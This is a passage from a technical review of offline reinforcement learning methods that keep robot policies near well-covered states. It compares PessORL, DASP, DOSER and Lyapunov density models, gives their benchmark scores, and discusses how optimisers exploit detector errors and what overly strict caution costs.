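PessORL scored higher than CQL on 15 of the 16 walking and running datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs. This comparison tests the penalty as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the detector contributed. The exponential would push down the highest values even if all states had equal shares, and Li and colleagues note that it makes an accurate detector less necessary.

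### Steering back to well-covered states

PessORL lowers the values of unfamiliar states, which affects the policy only indirectly. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) introduced DASP (density-aware safety perception), which directly rewards the policy for actions that lead back to common states.

Its detector is a variational model, related to the variational autoencoder in the braking simulation. One encoder turns a state and action into a code, another turns the next state into a code, and training makes the two codes agree. A decoder reconstructs the next state from the code. The model can therefore predict the next state and estimate its density, meaning how common it is in the data. During training, the algorithm adds a little noise to a logged state to imitate a robot that has drifted off course, lets the policy choose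 an action, and adds a bonus if the predicted next state has a high density. The bonus stops growing above a set density, so it doesn't push the policy toward the single most common state.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues' earlier method pulled the robot toward the specific states it would have reached had it not drifted. DASP accepts any well-covered state, which gives the policy more options.

On 15 D4RL datasets for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, DASP averaged 89.0, against 86.2 for OSR-10, the best earlier method. On six mazes it averaged 68.6, against 68.5 for the best rival, a negligible difference. In another test, outside forces pushed the robots into states that the data didn't cover. DASP had the highest score in seven of nine settings, but it also started from higher scores. Measured against each method's undisturbed result, DASP lost a larger share of its score than OSR-10 in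 eight of the nine settings. The percentages that Jiang and colleagues report don't quite match their own scores and are slightly more favourable to DASP, but they still favour OSR-10 in seven settings. DASP's higher scores under disturbance therefore seem to come from a better policy in general rather than a particular ability to recover.

The policy's score depends on the weight given to the density bonus. For the half-cheetah with medium data, the score was 66.0 with a weight of 0.01, 70.4 with 0.1 and 51.6 with 100. Jiang and colleagues chose the weights for their main results from tests like this one, which require running the policy in the simulator, so an engineer who had only a dataset would have to guess the weight.

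### Separating harmful from useful novelty

All of these methods treat novelty as bad. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Penalization* that an unfamiliar action may be better than anything in the data. Their method, DOSER, tries to distinguish good unfamiliar actions from bad ones.

DOSER uses two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted data. One learns the actions that the dataset contains for each state, and the other learns the states. To score an action, DOSER adds noise to it, uses the first model to remove the noise in a single step, and measures how far the result is from the original. A familiar action comes back nearly unchanged, so its error is small. The threshold is a percentile of the errors on the training data.

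When the policy proposes an action that fails this test, DOSER uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state for that action and for the best of ten familiar actions. The unfamiliar action counts as harmful if its next state is unfamiliar or has a lower value than the familiar action's next state. Training then pulls the unfamiliar action's value toward the lowest possible return, R_min/(1 − γ), where R_min is the smallest reward. Otherwise the action counts as useful, and training pulls its value toward the familiar action's value plus the difference in value between the two next states. If the familiar action is worth 50 and leads to a state worth 48, and the unfamiliar action leads to a state worth 53, the target is 55, before a scaling factor that Wang and colleagues also apply.

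They compared DOSER with two reduced versions on nine D4RL datasets. The averages are:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same penalty for every unfamiliar action | 91.6 |
| Penalty for harmful actions only | 92.1 |
| Penalty for harmful actions, bonus for useful ones | 93.2 |

Distinguishing useful novelty from harmful novelty added 1.6 points. The largest gain was 4.2 points, from 58.8 to 63.0, on the half-cheetah task with data collected throughout another agent's training. Most of DOSER's performance evidently comes from the diffusion detector and the plain penalty. An earlier method, A2PR, averaged 93.0 on the same datasets. DASP's scores on these nine datasets average 101.0, although neither study ran the other's method and the two may differ in much besides their detectors.

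Wang and colleagues also compared detectors directly on a toy task where an agent moves along a line. The diffusion model separated familiar from unfamiliar combinations of position and step size. A group of dynamics models, the kind of detector that PessORL uses, often classified unfamiliar combinations as familiar.

### Optimising against the detector

A test with randomly chosen anomalies can badly understate how often a detector fails during training. Even if the detector wrongly accepts only one unfamiliar state in a thousand, an optimiser that compares 10,000 unfamiliar states will find about ten that the detector accepts. The optimiser will then choose the one with the highest predicted value, which probably also has the largest error.

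Soft gates can also fail when a prediction is large enough to outweigh a small weight. At an anomaly score of 4, the earlier soft gate had a weight of 0.018, so a spurious value of 1,000 still becomes 18, twice the value of a familiar state worth 9. If the score keeps rising with distance from the data, the problem disappears far out, because the weight shrinks exponentially while a ReLU network's predictions grow only linearly. Deep SVDD's score is not guaranteed to keep rising, and wherever it has a density inversion, the optimiser gets both a high value and a high weight. Capping predictions at the largest return the task allows is a simple precaution, and Chang and colleagues' third version already includes it.

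*Rank2Reward* addresses the problem by retraining the detector. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's states from those the policy currently visits, and multiplies the learned reward by (D/(1 − D))^α, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state is the expert's. With α = 1, the factor is 9 when D is 0.9 and about 0.11 when D is 0.1. If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, that state becomes a negative example in the next round. This is probably the most direct remedy, but the policy has to act in the world to produce the examples, so the method can't be used to learn from a fixed dataset.

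Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, work from a fixed dataset and generate their own negative examples. Their method spreads out a set of navigation waypoints by making them repel each other like electric charges. A classifier keeps this repulsion from pushing the waypoints outside the region that the data cover. They create the classifier's negative examples by interpolating between two logged states or extrapolating beyond one of them, and they assume that the resulting points are unreachable unless they match a real state. This assumption is reasonable in a narrow maze but poor in an open room, where a robot can stand at nearly any point between two others.

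DOSER gives the optimiser a second model whose errors it can exploit. An unfamiliar action earns a bonus if the dynamics model predicts that it will lead to a familiar and valuable state, but the model is least reliable for unfamiliar actions. The policy may therefore learn actions that look good only because the prediction is wrong. Wang and colleagues list this dependence on the dynamics model as a limitation.

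### Paths that have to leave the data

DASP and DOSER check only the next state, which can be familiar even when the states that follow it are not. Suppose a fleet of test cars often drove onto the same icy bridge and then slid off in all directions. The approach to the bridge is common in the data, but each state after it is rare because the cars scattered. A gate that checks one step ahead lets the car approach at speed, and by the time it rejects an action, every available action leads to an unfamiliar state.

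In numbers, let the gate require a density of at least 0.02, and compare two routes:

| Route | First step | Second step | Third step, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the bridge | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Detour | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The bridge looks better for two steps, and on the third it fails.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues proposed *Lyapunov density models* in 2022 to deal with this. The idea is to replace the density of a state and action with the lowest density that the agent will have to pass through from there on, if it chooses well. Written with densities, the new quantity G satisfies

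G(s, a) = min{ p(s, a), max over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

where p(s, a) is the density of the pair in the data. Working backwards, the route over the bridge gets 0.001 at its very first step. The detour gets 0.04, assuming that the car can continue at that density or better. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays within a region.

The guarantee follows from the formula. If G(s, a) is at least 0.02, then the pair has a density of at least 0.02, and some next action also has a G of at least 0.02. The same applies at every later step, so the agent never has to leave the data. The set of such pairs resembles the recoverable set from runtime assurance, with "in the data" in place of "safe".

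However, the guarantee assumes an exact G and predictable motion. A network has to learn G, and because the formula contains a maximum over actions, G can be overestimated just as Q can. Jiang and colleagues cite this work as a reason for using density as guidance, and say that to their knowledge nobody had yet applied such guidance to correcting unfamiliar states in offline reinforcement learning. DASP adopts the use of density but doesn't look further ahead, since its bonus depends only on the next state.

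### The cost of too much caution

A gate that keeps an agent close to its training data also prevents it from doing much better than the behavior in that data. For example, if every driver in a log took a long route, a shorter one is unfamiliar, and a strong enough penalty will make the agent avoid it no matter how much time it would save.

An agent can still improve on its data without leaving it. If one driver handled the first half of a route well and another the second half, the agent can join the two halves. Li and colleagues credit this stitching for the good results of CQL and PessORL on mixed data. But they also report that PessORL did worse than plain imitation, which only tries to match the data, on four of the eight datasets that contained expert runs. They blame values that were too low. The half-cheetah's drop from 70.4 to 51.6 under DASP's heaviest weight looks similar.

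The right amount of caution depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found that narrow datasets, such as those with many expert runs, need a stricter threshold and a heavier penalty, while varied ones need a looser threshold and a lighter penalty.

The harm done by an overly strict familiarity weight also depends on where the weight is applied. In a shaping potential, it removes guidance toward the shortcut but leaves the shortcut's reward unchanged, so an agent that keeps exploring can still find it. In an offline value function, the penalty changes which policy is rated best, and the agent gathers no new experience that could correct the error.
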